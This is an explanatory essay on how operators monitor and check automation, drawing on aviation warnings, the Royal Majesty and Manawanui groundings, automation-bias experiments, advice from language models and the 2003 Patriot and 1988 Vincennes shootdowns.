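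An operator who cannot check a warning may be right to obey it even when it is probably false, because ignoring a true warning can do far more harm than obeying a false one. If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a needless climb, the pilot should climb even if only one advisory in 5,000 is true. The time and evidence available for checking vary considerably between aviation warnings.

| Warning | Time available | Evidence for a quick check | Cost of needless action | Best first response |
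|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution advisory | 15 to 35 seconds | Poor, since the pilot may see the wrong aircraft | A few hundred feet of altitude | Follow it |
| Terrain warning at night near high ground | Often seconds | Poor, since the position may be false | A climb and a second approach | Climb |
| Terrain warning at 35,000 feet | Ample | Good, from the barometric altimeter | An unplanned climb through other traffic | Check |
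| Tower conflict alert between converging aircraft | 26 seconds at Washington | Good on radar, poor from a crew that may be mistaken | Two short radio calls and perhaps an abandoned landing | Glance at the radar, then warn both crews |

A needless action can itself be unsafe. A pilot who climbs excessively in response to an advisory may create a new conflict with an aircraft above, so crews need to practise flying the requested rate as well as responding quickly.

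## Watching navigation automation that seldom fails at sea

A collision or terrain warning alerts the crew to something that needs attention. A ship's navigation system mostly just shows the right position, and the watch officer has to decide how often to check a system that has been right for years. People call officers complacent when they check too little, but the experiments behind the term suggest that complacency has more to do with where people look when they have several things to watch than with laziness.

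### Complacency as an allocation of attention

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the best-known of these experiments in 1993. Volunteers at a computer had to keep a drifting target in place with a joystick, manage fuel between tanks and oversee a set of gauges, all at the same time. Automation corrected gauge malfunctions but missed some, which the volunteers had to notice and respond to. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers, at about 88% or about 56%, and switched between those levels every ten minutes for the others.

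Automation with constant reliability and automation with variable reliability were both right about 72% of the time, averaged over the session. Volunteers caught roughly four in five of the malfunctions the automation missed when its reliability varied, but about one in three when it was constant. In a second experiment, the gauges were the only task, and people caught nearly all the missed malfunctions in both conditions. The malfunctions were therefore easy enough to see. People missed them in the first experiment because they were looking at the joystick and fuel tasks, and automation with constant reliability gave them little reason to look back at the gauges.

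Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the later research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure it. Practice does not cure it because most practice with a reliable system consists of watching it work, which teaches people to look elsewhere, unlike practice with a system that fails.

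### How often an officer should check

Neville Moray, whose pasteurisation-plant experiments helped start research on trust in automation, objected to this use of the word "complacency". He and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that an operator who rarely looks at something that rarely fails may be doing the right thing, and will still sometimes miss a failure. To show that an operator was complacent, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal monitor would look and show that the operator looked less often.

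A simple model gives an idea of what that standard involves. Suppose a navigation aid fails λ times an hour on average, a check costs c, and an undetected failure does damage at a rate of L an hour. An officer who checks every T hours spends c/T an hour on checking. A failure starts, on average, halfway between two checks and so goes unnoticed for T/2 hours. The total is

cost per hour = c/T + λLT/2

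and it is lowest when T = √(2c/λL). If a check costs 1, the aid fails once in 1,000 hours and damage builds up at 20 an hour, the officer should check every 10 hours. If the aid becomes 100 times as reliable, the best interval rises to 100 hours, which is only ten times as long. Moray was right that people should check a better system less often, but in this model the checks should not fall away as fast as the failures do.

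The model assumes that an undetected error does damage at a steady rate, which is its weak point at sea. Being 3 miles off track does a ship almost no harm in mid-ocean but can wreck it near a shoal. An ideal watch officer would therefore save most of the checks for the approach to land. The officer could reasonably leave the receiver unchecked for most of a night in deep water, but not enter a channel relying on it alone.

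### Thirty-three hours of dead reckoning

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket. The officers thought the ship was 17 miles away, in the shipping lane. Nobody was hurt, and the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) puts the repairs and lost revenue at about $7 million.

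The previous day, about 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the satellite receiver's antenna had separated enough for the receiver to lose its signal, according to the NTSB's letter summarising the case (1997). The cable ran loose across the roof of the bridge, where anyone could trip over it, and crew had painted over it at least twice.

Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which calculates the ship's present position from its last known position, heading and speed. It could not allow for the wind and current pushing the ship west-southwest. The error reached 17 miles after about 33 and a half hours, so the ship was drifting at around half a knot.

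The receiver signaled the change with a one-second chirp, like a wristwatch's, and then showed "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about the size of a playing card. All the watch officers knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them. The receiver could also have triggered a separate, louder alarm, but nobody had connected one.

The receiver also marked its data as invalid in the stream it sent to the autopilot. The autopilot's makers had expected a receiver with no satellite signal to send empty fields or stop transmitting, and they had not programmed the autopilot to check for that mark. The autopilot kept steering by positions that arrived labelled as satellite data.

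The crew's earlier experience may have made this harder to spot. Poor reception had sometimes made the position jump, which usually set off a loud autopilot alarm and made the map on the radar screen skid around for a few minutes. The officers complained of this much less after the company moved the antenna that February. They had learned to recognise poor reception by these signs, but the equipment seemed to be running normally when the signal was lost completely.

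### Checks that shared one error

The officers and the master monitored the ship's position, plotting it every hour, and the master came to the bridge or telephoned several times in the last watches. Judging by how often they checked, they were not especially complacent, but most of the information they looked at came from the same receiver.

| Check | Where the information came from | Result |
|---|---|---|
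| Hourly position on the paper chart | Satellite receiver | On track |
| Map drawn over the radar picture | Satellite receiver | On track |
| Off-track alarm | Satellite receiver | Silent |
| Autopilot's comparison of two positions | Satellite receiver, and the autopilot's own dead reckoning | Silent |
| Second officer's report of the second buoy | Satellite receiver, since he had not seen the buoy | On track |
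| Loran-C, a radio system using stations on land | Independent | Correct when the master had it checked after the grounding |
| Depth alarm | Independent | Set at 0 metres, so silent |

The autopilot's comparison was the most sophisticated of these. It calculated its own dead-reckoning position and sounded an alarm if the receiver's differed by more than 200 metres, which would catch a sudden jump. But when the receiver was also using dead reckoning, the autopilot was comparing two versions of the same calculation.

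The test had a second weakness, because the autopilot reset its own position to the receiver's whenever the two agreed. At half a knot, an error takes about 13 minutes to grow to 200 metres. A receiver that drifted that slowly for any other reason could therefore also have passed the test, as long as the autopilot reset itself more often than every 13 minutes. This matters for deliberate interference too, because a false signal that pulls a ship off course gradually is harder to detect than one that makes its position jump.

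Comparing the receiver with Loran-C would have exposed the error in about a minute. If that minute costs $7 and a grounding costs $7 million, the comparison is worthwhile when it has more than a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a grounding. One such check before the ship entered the shipping lane would have been justified even with a very good receiver. The company told officers to check the position at least every 30 minutes, but didn't say how or require them to compare the two systems.

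The chief officer testified that he had compared the Loran-C and satellite positions at 5 p.m. and 6 p.m., and that Loran-C put the ship about a mile southeast of the satellite position. This is hard to believe, because at a steady drift the ship would by then have been some 14 miles to the west.

### Explaining away the buoys and lights

At about 6:45 p.m. the chief officer saw a radar target where and when he expected the first buoy of the shipping lane. Glare from the setting sun stopped him from confirming it by eye. The master asked only whether he had detected the buoy, and the chief officer did not mention that he hadn't seen it. The target was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles west-southwest of the expected one. By coincidence, the ship had by then drifted almost exactly that far.

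The second officer took over at 8 p.m. The lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights to port. Radio towers on Nantucket carry red lights like these, but ships generally cannot see them from the traffic lane, about 30 miles away. He acknowledged the reports and did nothing. He never saw the second buoy but told the master he had, because the receiver showed the ship on track and he thought the radar might have failed to pick the buoy up. Shortly after 10:10 p.m., a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The ship ran aground at 10:25.

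Each clue had an innocent explanation, and an officer who took them one at a time could dismiss them all. He needed to consider them together, as some invented figures show. Suppose the odds that the position was badly wrong started at 1 in 1,000. If an officer would fail to find the buoy one time in 20 when the ship was on track and every time when it was off track, the missing buoy raises those odds to about 1 in 50. If the red lights are also 50 times as likely to be visible from the wrong place as from the right one, the two clues together raise the odds to about even.

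The attention account of complacency does not fit this part of the story very well. The weather was clear, the sea was calm, and the second officer had two lookouts reporting to him. He had the evidence but discounted it because the automation disagreed, which is closer to automation bias. The NTSB's probable cause included the officers' "overreliance" on automated features, the second officer's failure to act on the clues, the company's poor training, and defects in the design of the bridge system and the procedures for using it. It seems right to keep all of these, because a more attentive second officer would have saved the ship that night, and a connected alarm would have given every officer since the previous noon a chance to do so.

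The autopilot's manufacturer warned in its navigation manual that an officer overseeing a faultless system might lose interest, and suggested automating the supervision too as the next stage of development. The Royal Majesty already had an automatic check, but it failed because it had no independent information.

### Manawanui and the autopilot nobody noticed

HMNZS Manawanui, a New Zealand navy ship, hit a reef on 5 October 2024 while surveying the seabed off Upolu, Samoa. All 75 people aboard survived, and the ship sank the next day. ABC News' *Crew mistakes caused the sinking of a New Zealand navy ship* reports that it was the first ship the country's navy had lost at sea since the Second World War.

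In this case the automation did not fail. The New Zealand Defence Force (NZDF) ordered a court of inquiry, which reconstructed the last minutes from the voyage recorder. The times below come from its report, *Court of Inquiry*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:11:13 | The ship turns towards land under manual control |
| 18:13:08 | The autopilot is on, judging by how the thrusters move |
| 18:14:47 | The officer tries to turn right, and the thrusters do not follow |
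| 18:15:57 | He reports "no steering to starboard" |
| 18:17:00 | He orders full power astern, but both thrusters still push ahead |
| 18:17:59 | The ship first touches the reef, at about 10.7 knots |
| 18:27:40 | Someone switches off the autopilot, and control returns |

Manawanui steered with azimuth thrusters, propellers that swivel to push in any direction. They had to turn round to drive the ship astern. The autopilot was holding the thrusters on the old heading, so the extra power the officer applied to stop the ship apparently drove it forward faster. The ship had been doing about 6 knots a few minutes earlier. To him this must have looked like a machinery failure, and he said he was trying to save the ship.

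Although the diagnosis of a thruster failure was wrong, the procedure for one would have worked because its first step was to take the ship out of autopilot. Nobody did so for nearly 13 minutes after the first failed turn. By the time someone on the bridge asked whether to take it out of auto, the ship had been aground for over nine minutes.

The officer was watching closely and giving orders every few seconds, so complacency is the wrong explanation. He did not know that the autopilot was on, so his trust in it had little to do with what happened. The ship had also switched between manual and automatic steering several times in the previous half hour, which makes it easier to lose track of the mode. The court had to infer the mode from the movement of the thrusters, because when the autopilot was on, one stayed in line with the ship while the other steered. The bridge team could in principle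 have made the same inference, but it would have been difficult while they were heading for a reef.

The court found that the direct cause was a series of human errors. NZDF's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025), the announcement of the full report, lists twelve further contributing factors, including gaps in training and supervision. The officer steering the ship held the navy's certificate for this vessel, but the officer supervising him and the captain did not. The supervising officer also had not finished the thruster courses. A supervisor who knew the ship better might have asked about the autopilot in the two minutes between the words "no steering to starboard" and the ship hitting the reef.

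The two groundings support different remedies. More frequent monitoring would have done little on the Royal Majesty without an independent source of position. Loran-C would not have helped Manawanui's crew, who knew where they were but not what was steering the ship. A clearer display could help with that, as could a habit of saying the mode aloud at every change. Manawanui's voyage recorder picked up no one announcing the last turn towards land.

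### Watching several ships from shore

Shipping companies and researchers are developing vessels that an operator supervises from a control room on land. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) reviewed 100 studies of such ships in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*. They distinguish remote control, where the operator steers in real time, from remote supervision, where the operator watches and steps in when needed. A supervisor may have to judge the incoming information and decide whether to take over, or may stand by until the system signals that it needs help.

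Operators have much less work if they wait for the system to request intervention, and this approach works for faults that the system can recognise. The Royal Majesty's autopilot would never have requested intervention, because it calculated that the ship was on track. Waiting for a request gives an operator no protection against this kind of error.

An operator ashore also loses information that a crew gets without trying. The Royal Majesty's master ran to the bridge because he felt the ship lean, and lookouts saw the lights and the water ahead. Cameras, microphones and radar can replace some of this, and Zhang and colleagues describe proposals for immersive displays and small drones that scan ahead of the vessel. But all of this information reaches the operator through sensors and a communication link, so one failure could remove several sources at once.

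Remote supervision makes more economic sense if one person can watch several ships, but that person then has competing tasks, as in the 1993 experiment. An operator with six ships can give each one at most ten minutes of attention an hour on average. Suppose each ship needs help once in ten hours, for 20 minutes each time. When one ship needs help, there is about a 16% chance that at least one of the other five already does, compared with about 7% if the operator has three ships. These figures assume that problems arise independently. A storm or interference with satellite signals would affect every ship in the area at once, and the operator would face something like an alarm flood.

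Operators also need time to take over. A ship at 12 knots covers about 370 metres a minute. The officer on Manawanui was already at the controls and had a little over three minutes between the first failed turn and the reef. Someone who had been watching another vessel might spend two of those minutes working out where Manawanui was, what it was doing and which mode it was in. Zhang and colleagues identify handovers and emergencies as the points where unsafe human actions concentrate. They reached this conclusion largely by analysing how control passes between people and machines, so it is better evidence of where problems may arise than of how often they do.

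The review also repeats the common estimate that human error accounts for 89% to 96% of collisions at sea. Removing the crew is less obvious a gain than such figures suggest. An investigator could attribute both groundings to human error, but the Royal Majesty would have run aground even with nobody on the bridge, and someone ashore would eventually have to monitor a ship without a crew.

Experiments with professional mariners could show how serious these problems are. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, describes a project on faulty ship automation, coordinated from Espoo, Finland. Participants will first navigate a simulated ship by hand, then supervise an automated passage that includes a deliberately bad decision. Some will receive training in trust calibration. The researchers plan to compare ship's officers with technically trained people from outside shipping.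 They also aim to write a procedure for when and how to intervene, modelled on the "night orders" that captains leave for their officers.

The comparison between officers and outsiders could be very useful to companies deciding whom to hire. The test of training will need to separate the effect of the course from the effect of having just seen the automation make a mistake, which will put people on their guard whether or not they were trained. Both the trained and untrained groups would therefore have to face a second fault of a different kind, preferably after a long stretch without faults. A single fault in a short session would also be weak evidence of how people keep watch when months may pass between failures.

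### The code for autonomous ships

In 2017, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that sets rules for shipping, began reviewing how its rules apply to autonomous ships. It recognises four degrees of autonomy. The first covers ships with automated functions and a crew aboard, the second covers remotely controlled ships with a crew aboard, the third covers remotely controlled ships with nobody aboard, and the fourth covers ships that make their own decisions. Zhang and colleagues point out that people ashore still monitor and support the vessel even at the fourth degree.

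The IMO decided to write a separate code for autonomous ships, beginning with a non-mandatory version that its Maritime Safety Committee scheduled for adoption in May 2026. The draft that Zhang and colleagues describe treats human factors as a core concern and includes a provision on the operating environment and the people in it, covering risk assessment, system design and connectivity. In 2023, an IMO working group agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master, who need not be aboard but must have the means to intervene. The group also accepted that one master could be responsible for several ships under certain conditions.

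Requiring that operators be able to intervene is a sensible minimum, but Manawanui's crew could intervene throughout and took nearly 13 minutes to do so. A stronger rule would limit how many ships one person may supervise, based on how quickly that person can notice a fault, understand it and take control. Operators would have to demonstrate that speed in a simulator, and the tests should include some faults that the ship's own system does not report.

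## Checking the advice of a decision aid

An alarm signals that something is wrong, and the operator has to work out the cause and the response. A decision aid also diagnoses the problem, recommends a response, or does both. In a refinery, an alarm might signal high pressure in a vessel, while a decision aid would name a stuck valve as the cause and recommend opening a bypass. The aid takes over the hardest part of the job, but it also gives the operator an answer before they have formed their own.

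The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka call the errors that can follow "automation bias" and divide them into two types. In a commission error, the operator follows wrong advice, either without checking it or despite evidence against it, for example by opening the bypass when the valve is working. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the aid did not report it, for example by overlooking the rising pressure when the valve sticks.

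### The false engine fire

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes its displays as much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check a warning of an engine fire against five other indicators. The warning display then falsely reported a fire, and virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

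The pilots' false memories help explain the contradiction. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, reports that pilots justified the shutdown with several other indicators they "remembered" confirming the fire, though none of these had been present. An investigator who relied on interviews would have concluded that the pilots had checked the message and found good evidence for it.

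A glance at the other indicators takes seconds, and the pilots themselves thought the decision required more than the message.

### What the aid gained and what it lost

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that compared people with and without an aid. Eighty students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge left its normal range or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. They knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges and map never did.

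The aid was right about 88 of the 100 events, silent about 6 and wrong about 6. The table gives the average number of correct responses. The unaided figure for the six events with wrong advice is the total minus the other rows.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave right advice | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no advice | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave wrong advice | 6 | 2.1 | About 6 |
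| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with a decision aid missed 41% of the events it did not report, compared with 3% for students without one. Those with the aid followed 65% of its wrong advice, and almost a quarter of them followed all of it.

The aid still improved the total by five events. However, a student who did exactly what it recommended would have scored 88, so students' monitoring of the instruments added almost nothing to the aid's own accuracy. Each of the aid's errors lowered the total about four times as much as each correct output raised it. If students had kept the same habits with a worse aid, the aid would have stopped helping once its reliability fell to about 80%, although they would probably have checked a worse aid more often.

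Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66). In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested ways to make people check the aid's advice. Telling students they must verify it did not significantly reduce commission errors, nor did adding the word "Verify" to every message or having a second person in the crew. Explaining commission and omission errors and how to avoid them cut commission errors from 3.8 to 2.6 out of 6. Even these students followed wrong advice 43% of the time, and the explanation did not reduce omission errors.

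### Who looked and who did not

A person who wrongly follows a decision aid may have ignored the evidence, or looked at it and followed the aid anyway. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) distinguished these cases by recording what people opened on the screen.

Their participants were engineering students supervising a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Nine kinds of fault could occur, and an aid offered a diagnosis for each. To check a diagnosis, a student had to click on a tank, flow meter or graph, which revealed its hidden readings for 10 seconds. The researchers had worked out which readings would settle each diagnosis, usually two to four, so they could tell from the clicks whether a student had opened all of them.

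In the first experiment, 42 students worked with one of three versions of the aid, and 14 worked without one. The researchers warned the aided students to check every diagnosis. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students accepted it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the readings they needed to check it, and these readings clearly contradicted the aid. Students who caught the error had spent longer than usual on each reading. Those who missed it spent no longer than they did when the aid was right, which suggests that they never noticed the conflict.

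Manzey and colleagues tested this explanation with another 88 students. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | 18 of 42 | 11 of 88 |
| Had not opened all the necessary readings | 7 | 6 |
| Had opened them all | 11 | 5 |
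| Had opened them all but could not recall them correctly | Not tested | 4 |
| Had opened them all and recalled the contradiction | Not tested | 1 |

Three of the four students with faulty recall reported the normal nitrogen flow that the aid's diagnosis implied, although the meter had shown a much lower flow. By contrast, only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis failed to recall what they had checked.

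Manzey and colleagues conclude that these students looked without taking in what they saw. The students may instead have read the meter correctly but remembered it as fitting their decision, as the pilots may have done with the engine fire. The short viewing times in the first experiment suggest inattention, but four students are too few to establish which explanation is right.

When people do not look at the readings, the obvious remedy is to make looking easier. Students opened 97.6% of what they needed when two readings were enough to test the diagnosis, but completed only 91.1% of the steps when they also had to intervene in the system. Putting the relevant readings beside the advice would remove some of the effort of checking.

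It would do much less for the 11 students who had already opened everything. A supervisor who audited their clicks would have judged them diligent. They might need a step they could not complete without reading the display, such as entering the nitrogen flow before accepting the diagnosis, or making their own diagnosis before seeing the aid's. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure* provides some support for the second idea. It found that an aid could reduce the harm done by time pressure only if its advice came after the person's own assessment.

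The student who recalled the contradiction and still accepted the diagnosis could not clearly explain why. He needed to know when the readings should outweigh the aid's diagnosis. Easier access to the readings or closer attention to them would not have helped him, because he already had the information.

How common each problem is at work remains uncertain. In two earlier experiments by the same research group, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of them had not checked it fully. The volunteers in 2012 had used the system for hours, whereas operators may use one for years. The half of the group who had never seen the aid fail made nine of the 11 errors in the second experiment.

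### The first failure after correct advice

An aid can fail by giving a wrong answer or by giving none. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared these failures in another process-control simulation. Two groups first received perfect advice for several trials. Then the aid unexpectedly gave one group a wrong diagnosis and the other no diagnosis. A control group worked without an aid throughout.

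Wrong advice and missing advice both hurt performance, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. People who received no advice took longer and were only somewhat less accurate. This makes sense if they knew there was a fault to diagnose, because getting no answer would then prompt them to work it out themselves, while getting a wrong one would not.

An aid's failure to give advice is more dangerous when the operator also depends on that aid to notice the problem. Students in Skitka's study missed two in five of the events their aid did not report, and a gauge returned to normal after 10 seconds if they did nothing. A plant can reduce this danger by keeping its alarms separate from its fault-diagnosis software, so that the alarms still sound when the diagnosis fails.

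Wickens and colleagues recommend that an aid indicate when it is less confident. An aid could go further and withhold doubtful diagnoses, so that operators would sometimes get no answer instead of a wrong one. They would then have to diagnose more of the difficult cases themselves, which is worthwhile only if they have the time and are reasonably good at it.

The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues did not show that a longer run of correct advice makes the first failure more dangerous. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 after twenty. The groups were too small to establish that longer experience helps, but the result suggests that people can become too dependent on an aid very quickly. The students' practice sessions, in which the aid was always right, may have been enough to cause this.

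Professionals are also vulnerable to wrong advice. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on the wings or the tail. The two kinds of icing require different responses. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Either aid improved pilots' decisions when it was right, but when it was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel the aircraft behaving in ways that contradicted it. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid also recommended a response.

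*Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) reports a similar trade-off in a simulated air traffic control task. Participants with an aid detected conflicts between aircraft more accurately than unaided participants when the aid was right, but made more errors when it was wrong.

### What makes a check worth having

The grounding of the Royal Majesty showed that a check adds little if it relies on the same source as the automation. Suppose an aid is wrong in 5% of cases, 4% because of a faulty sensor and 1% because of faulty reasoning. The operator compares its advice with a second display, which always agrees when the aid is right. If the display has its own sensor and exposes 90% of the aid's errors, agreement lowers the chance that the advice is wrong from 5% to about 0.5%. If the display uses the same sensor, it can expose only the reasoning errors, and even exposing 90% of those lowers the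 chance only to about 4.1%.

An operator may feel equally reassured by two matching displays whether they have separate sources or share one. This is a problem for Mosier's argument that pilots in electronic cockpits should judge information mainly by its coherence, meaning whether the displays are consistent with one another and with the situation. An inconsistency is a good reason to investigate, but matching displays are good evidence only when their sources are separate. Mosier also recognises the need for outside evidence, noting that smoke or an unusual sound can help a pilot diagnose a fault in an electronic system.

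Operators also need enough time to find and understand the evidence. Mosier describes a 2007 experiment in which pilots had to diagnose problems, sometimes from contradictory information. When the information conflicted, they generally took longer, looked up more and double-checked. When they had to decide quickly, though, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. Contradictory information made these effects of time pressure worse. Requiring someone to check the advice therefore does little to ensure a thorough check unless the schedule leaves time for one.

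The person checking must also be good enough to improve on the aid. Suppose an aid is right in 95 of 100 cases, and an operator corrects three of its five errors but also overturns 5% of its right answers. The operator fixes three cases and spoils about five, leaving about 93 right, slightly fewer than the aid alone. At this rate of detection, the operator would have to overturn fewer than about 3% of the right answers to help. If the aid were right in 99 cases, the limit would be 0.6%. As aids improve, people need more skill to check them usefully, but they get less practice at doing the work themselves. In the experiments on time pressure, people working with an aid mostly performed worse than the aid would have on its own.

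Part of an operator's skill is knowing what a reading means in the current mode. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed into mountains near Strasbourg after its crew apparently set "-33" for the descent. They seem to have intended an angle of 3.3 degrees, which is roughly 800 feet a minute at a normal approach speed. In the active mode, the setting commanded a descent of 3,300 feet a minute, but a pilot who checked only the number would have seen the one he expected.

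Finally, operators must be free to reject the advice. A company can formally give them this authority but take most of it away in practice, for example by requiring a written explanation for every rejection but none for an acceptance. Operators then have good reason to accept doubtful advice, especially when a lot of work is waiting.

Making operators answerable for the result does not necessarily make them check the aid's advice. In the 1998 simulation, the researchers' attempts to hold pilots accountable had no significant effect. Mosier reports that pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation verified it more often and made fewer errors. Those pilots may have been more careful in general, so this is weak evidence that a company could get the same result by assigning responsibility.

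### Advice from language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can advise on almost anything and give reasons in fluent prose. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* reports that in February 2026 two academics at Wharton, a US business school, introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for when a person "relinquishes cognitive control and adopts the AI's judgment as their own". Their research is a reason to look for the same behaviour in control rooms, but it concerned lay users, so it can't show how often trained operators with instruments and a procedure to follow would do the same.

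The term also covers only part of the problem. It fits the students who accepted a diagnosis without checking it, but is less apt for those who opened every reading and still missed the contradiction. An operator may try hard to check a language model's advice and still fail.

A written explanation could make operators more likely to accept a wrong recommendation, because reading the reasons may feel like checking it. If the model has misread a sensor log, its reasons will probably contain the same mistake, so they don't provide an independent check. An explanation is more useful when it points to something the operator can look up elsewhere. For example, an operator can check "vibration at the pump has doubled since 10:40" against a particular instrument, but has little way to test "the pump is probably failing."

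The article's closest evidence from professionals comes from office work. An eight-month study of generative AI at a US technology company found that productivity rose sharply, but with "cognitive fatigue, burnout, and weakened decision-making". Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level software engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI assistance. A senior engineer has the skill to judge such changes, presumably has the authority to refuse them, and can run tests that do not depend on the model's description of its work. Finding enough time may be harder. Someone who spends a whole eight-hour day approving 40 changes has 12 minutes for each, or 6 if AI doubles the number of changes.

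## Identifying targets with military systems

An air-defence crew may have only seconds to act on a label of "friendly", "unknown" or "hostile". Combat can also take away other things the crew needs to check the label usefully, such as independent evidence and the freedom to reject it.

### How a track gets its label

Radar picks up echoes, and software links successive echoes from one object into a track showing its position, height, speed and direction. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the US Army's Patriot missile batteries and the US Navy's Aegis system then identify the object. Aegis runs air defence on the Navy's cruisers and destroyers. Both systems use the track's location and speed, any electronic signals the object gives off, and its response to identification friend or foe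 (IFF). For IFF, the ship or battery transmits a coded challenge, and a friendly aircraft's transponder returns the right code.

An operator can weigh this evidence and choose the label, or software can apply rules set in advance. Errors can enter at each stage.

| Stage | Example of an error | What the crew may see |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Software swaps the tracks of two aircraft flying close together | A track with another aircraft's history |
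| IFF | The aircraft's transponder or the ship's own equipment fails | An aircraft that does not reply |
| Data link | Another unit's information arrives late or not at all | A friendly aircraft with no label, or one aircraft shown twice |
| Classification rule | The rule for missiles also fits some aircraft | A clear but wrong label |

IFF can confirm that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply does not prove that it is hostile, and it is weaker evidence when the equipment is faulty. In a hypothetical case, a crew puts the odds that a track is hostile at 1 to 10. If 2% of friendly aircraft fail to reply when IFF is working, a missing reply raises those odds to 5 to 1. If the ship's own equipment is failing half the time, it raises them only to about 1 to 5. The track looks the same in both cases, so a crew who don't know about the fault will think the aircraft is probably hostile when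 it is probably friendly.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a US fighter pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired at it.

In both shootdowns, Patriot's software misclassified the aircraft, identifying the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. This kind of error also leaves crews less time to correct it. They can often watch a doubtful aircraft for a while or ask headquarters about it, but they can't wait long if they think a missile is coming. Army guidance from 2002 warned that crews have very little time to decide about ballistic missiles.

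The guidance also made automatic engagement the default, which means Patriot fires unless someone stops it. But Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, in which the system picks out threats and a person decides whether to engage. That person approved engaging a misidentified track, so requiring human approval did not prevent the error.

Critics blamed the Army's training for relying on rote drills and giving crews little practice in judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged crews to trust it, although analysts later disputed how many missiles it had hit. One researcher quoted by Kahn and colleagues concluded that a semi-automatic system run by poorly trained staff is in effect fully automatic.

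In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. According to Kahn and colleagues, the board found a series of human and machine failures and concluded that Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software did not suit the mission. The Army preferred automatic mode because it was faster, but speed is more dangerous when most nearby aircraft are friendly.

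How much operators should trust a "missile" label depends partly on how common missiles are relative to friendly aircraft. Suppose software mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile and never misses a real missile. If 2,000 friendly aircraft fly past for every enemy missile, two out of three "missile" labels will be wrong. Its labels would be far more trustworthy in a war with many missiles and few friendly aircraft.

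Kahn and colleagues treat the shootdowns as a case of automation bias. The term fits less well if the crews had only seconds to act and nothing to check the label against. In that case, more scepticism would have left them guessing, and training in judgement would not have helped much without better information.

### Patriot and Aegis compared

The two systems offer similar levels of automation. In both, operators can identify tracks manually or leave it to software, and can fire the missiles themselves or let the system fire unless someone stops it. Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and Navy nevertheless developed different habits, with the Army favouring automated decisions and the Navy favouring human ones.

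On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF might not be working properly and advised getting as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that did not reply. But it also said that if time was short and the correct reply did not come, the crew must assume the contact was an enemy, so crews could act on doubts about IFF only when they had time for another check.

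The Navy's approach did not prevent an even deadlier mistake in July 1988, when the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and its crew had received warnings of a possible attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before.

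These cases do not show that organisation explains the difference between the two kinds of error, because the kind of error a crew could make depended on whether its machine was right. Patriot's software gave wrong labels, which its crews accepted, while Aegis gave correct information, which its crew misread or overlooked. The Army crews might have done no better than the Navy crew with correct information, and the Navy crew might have accepted a wrong label from Patriot.

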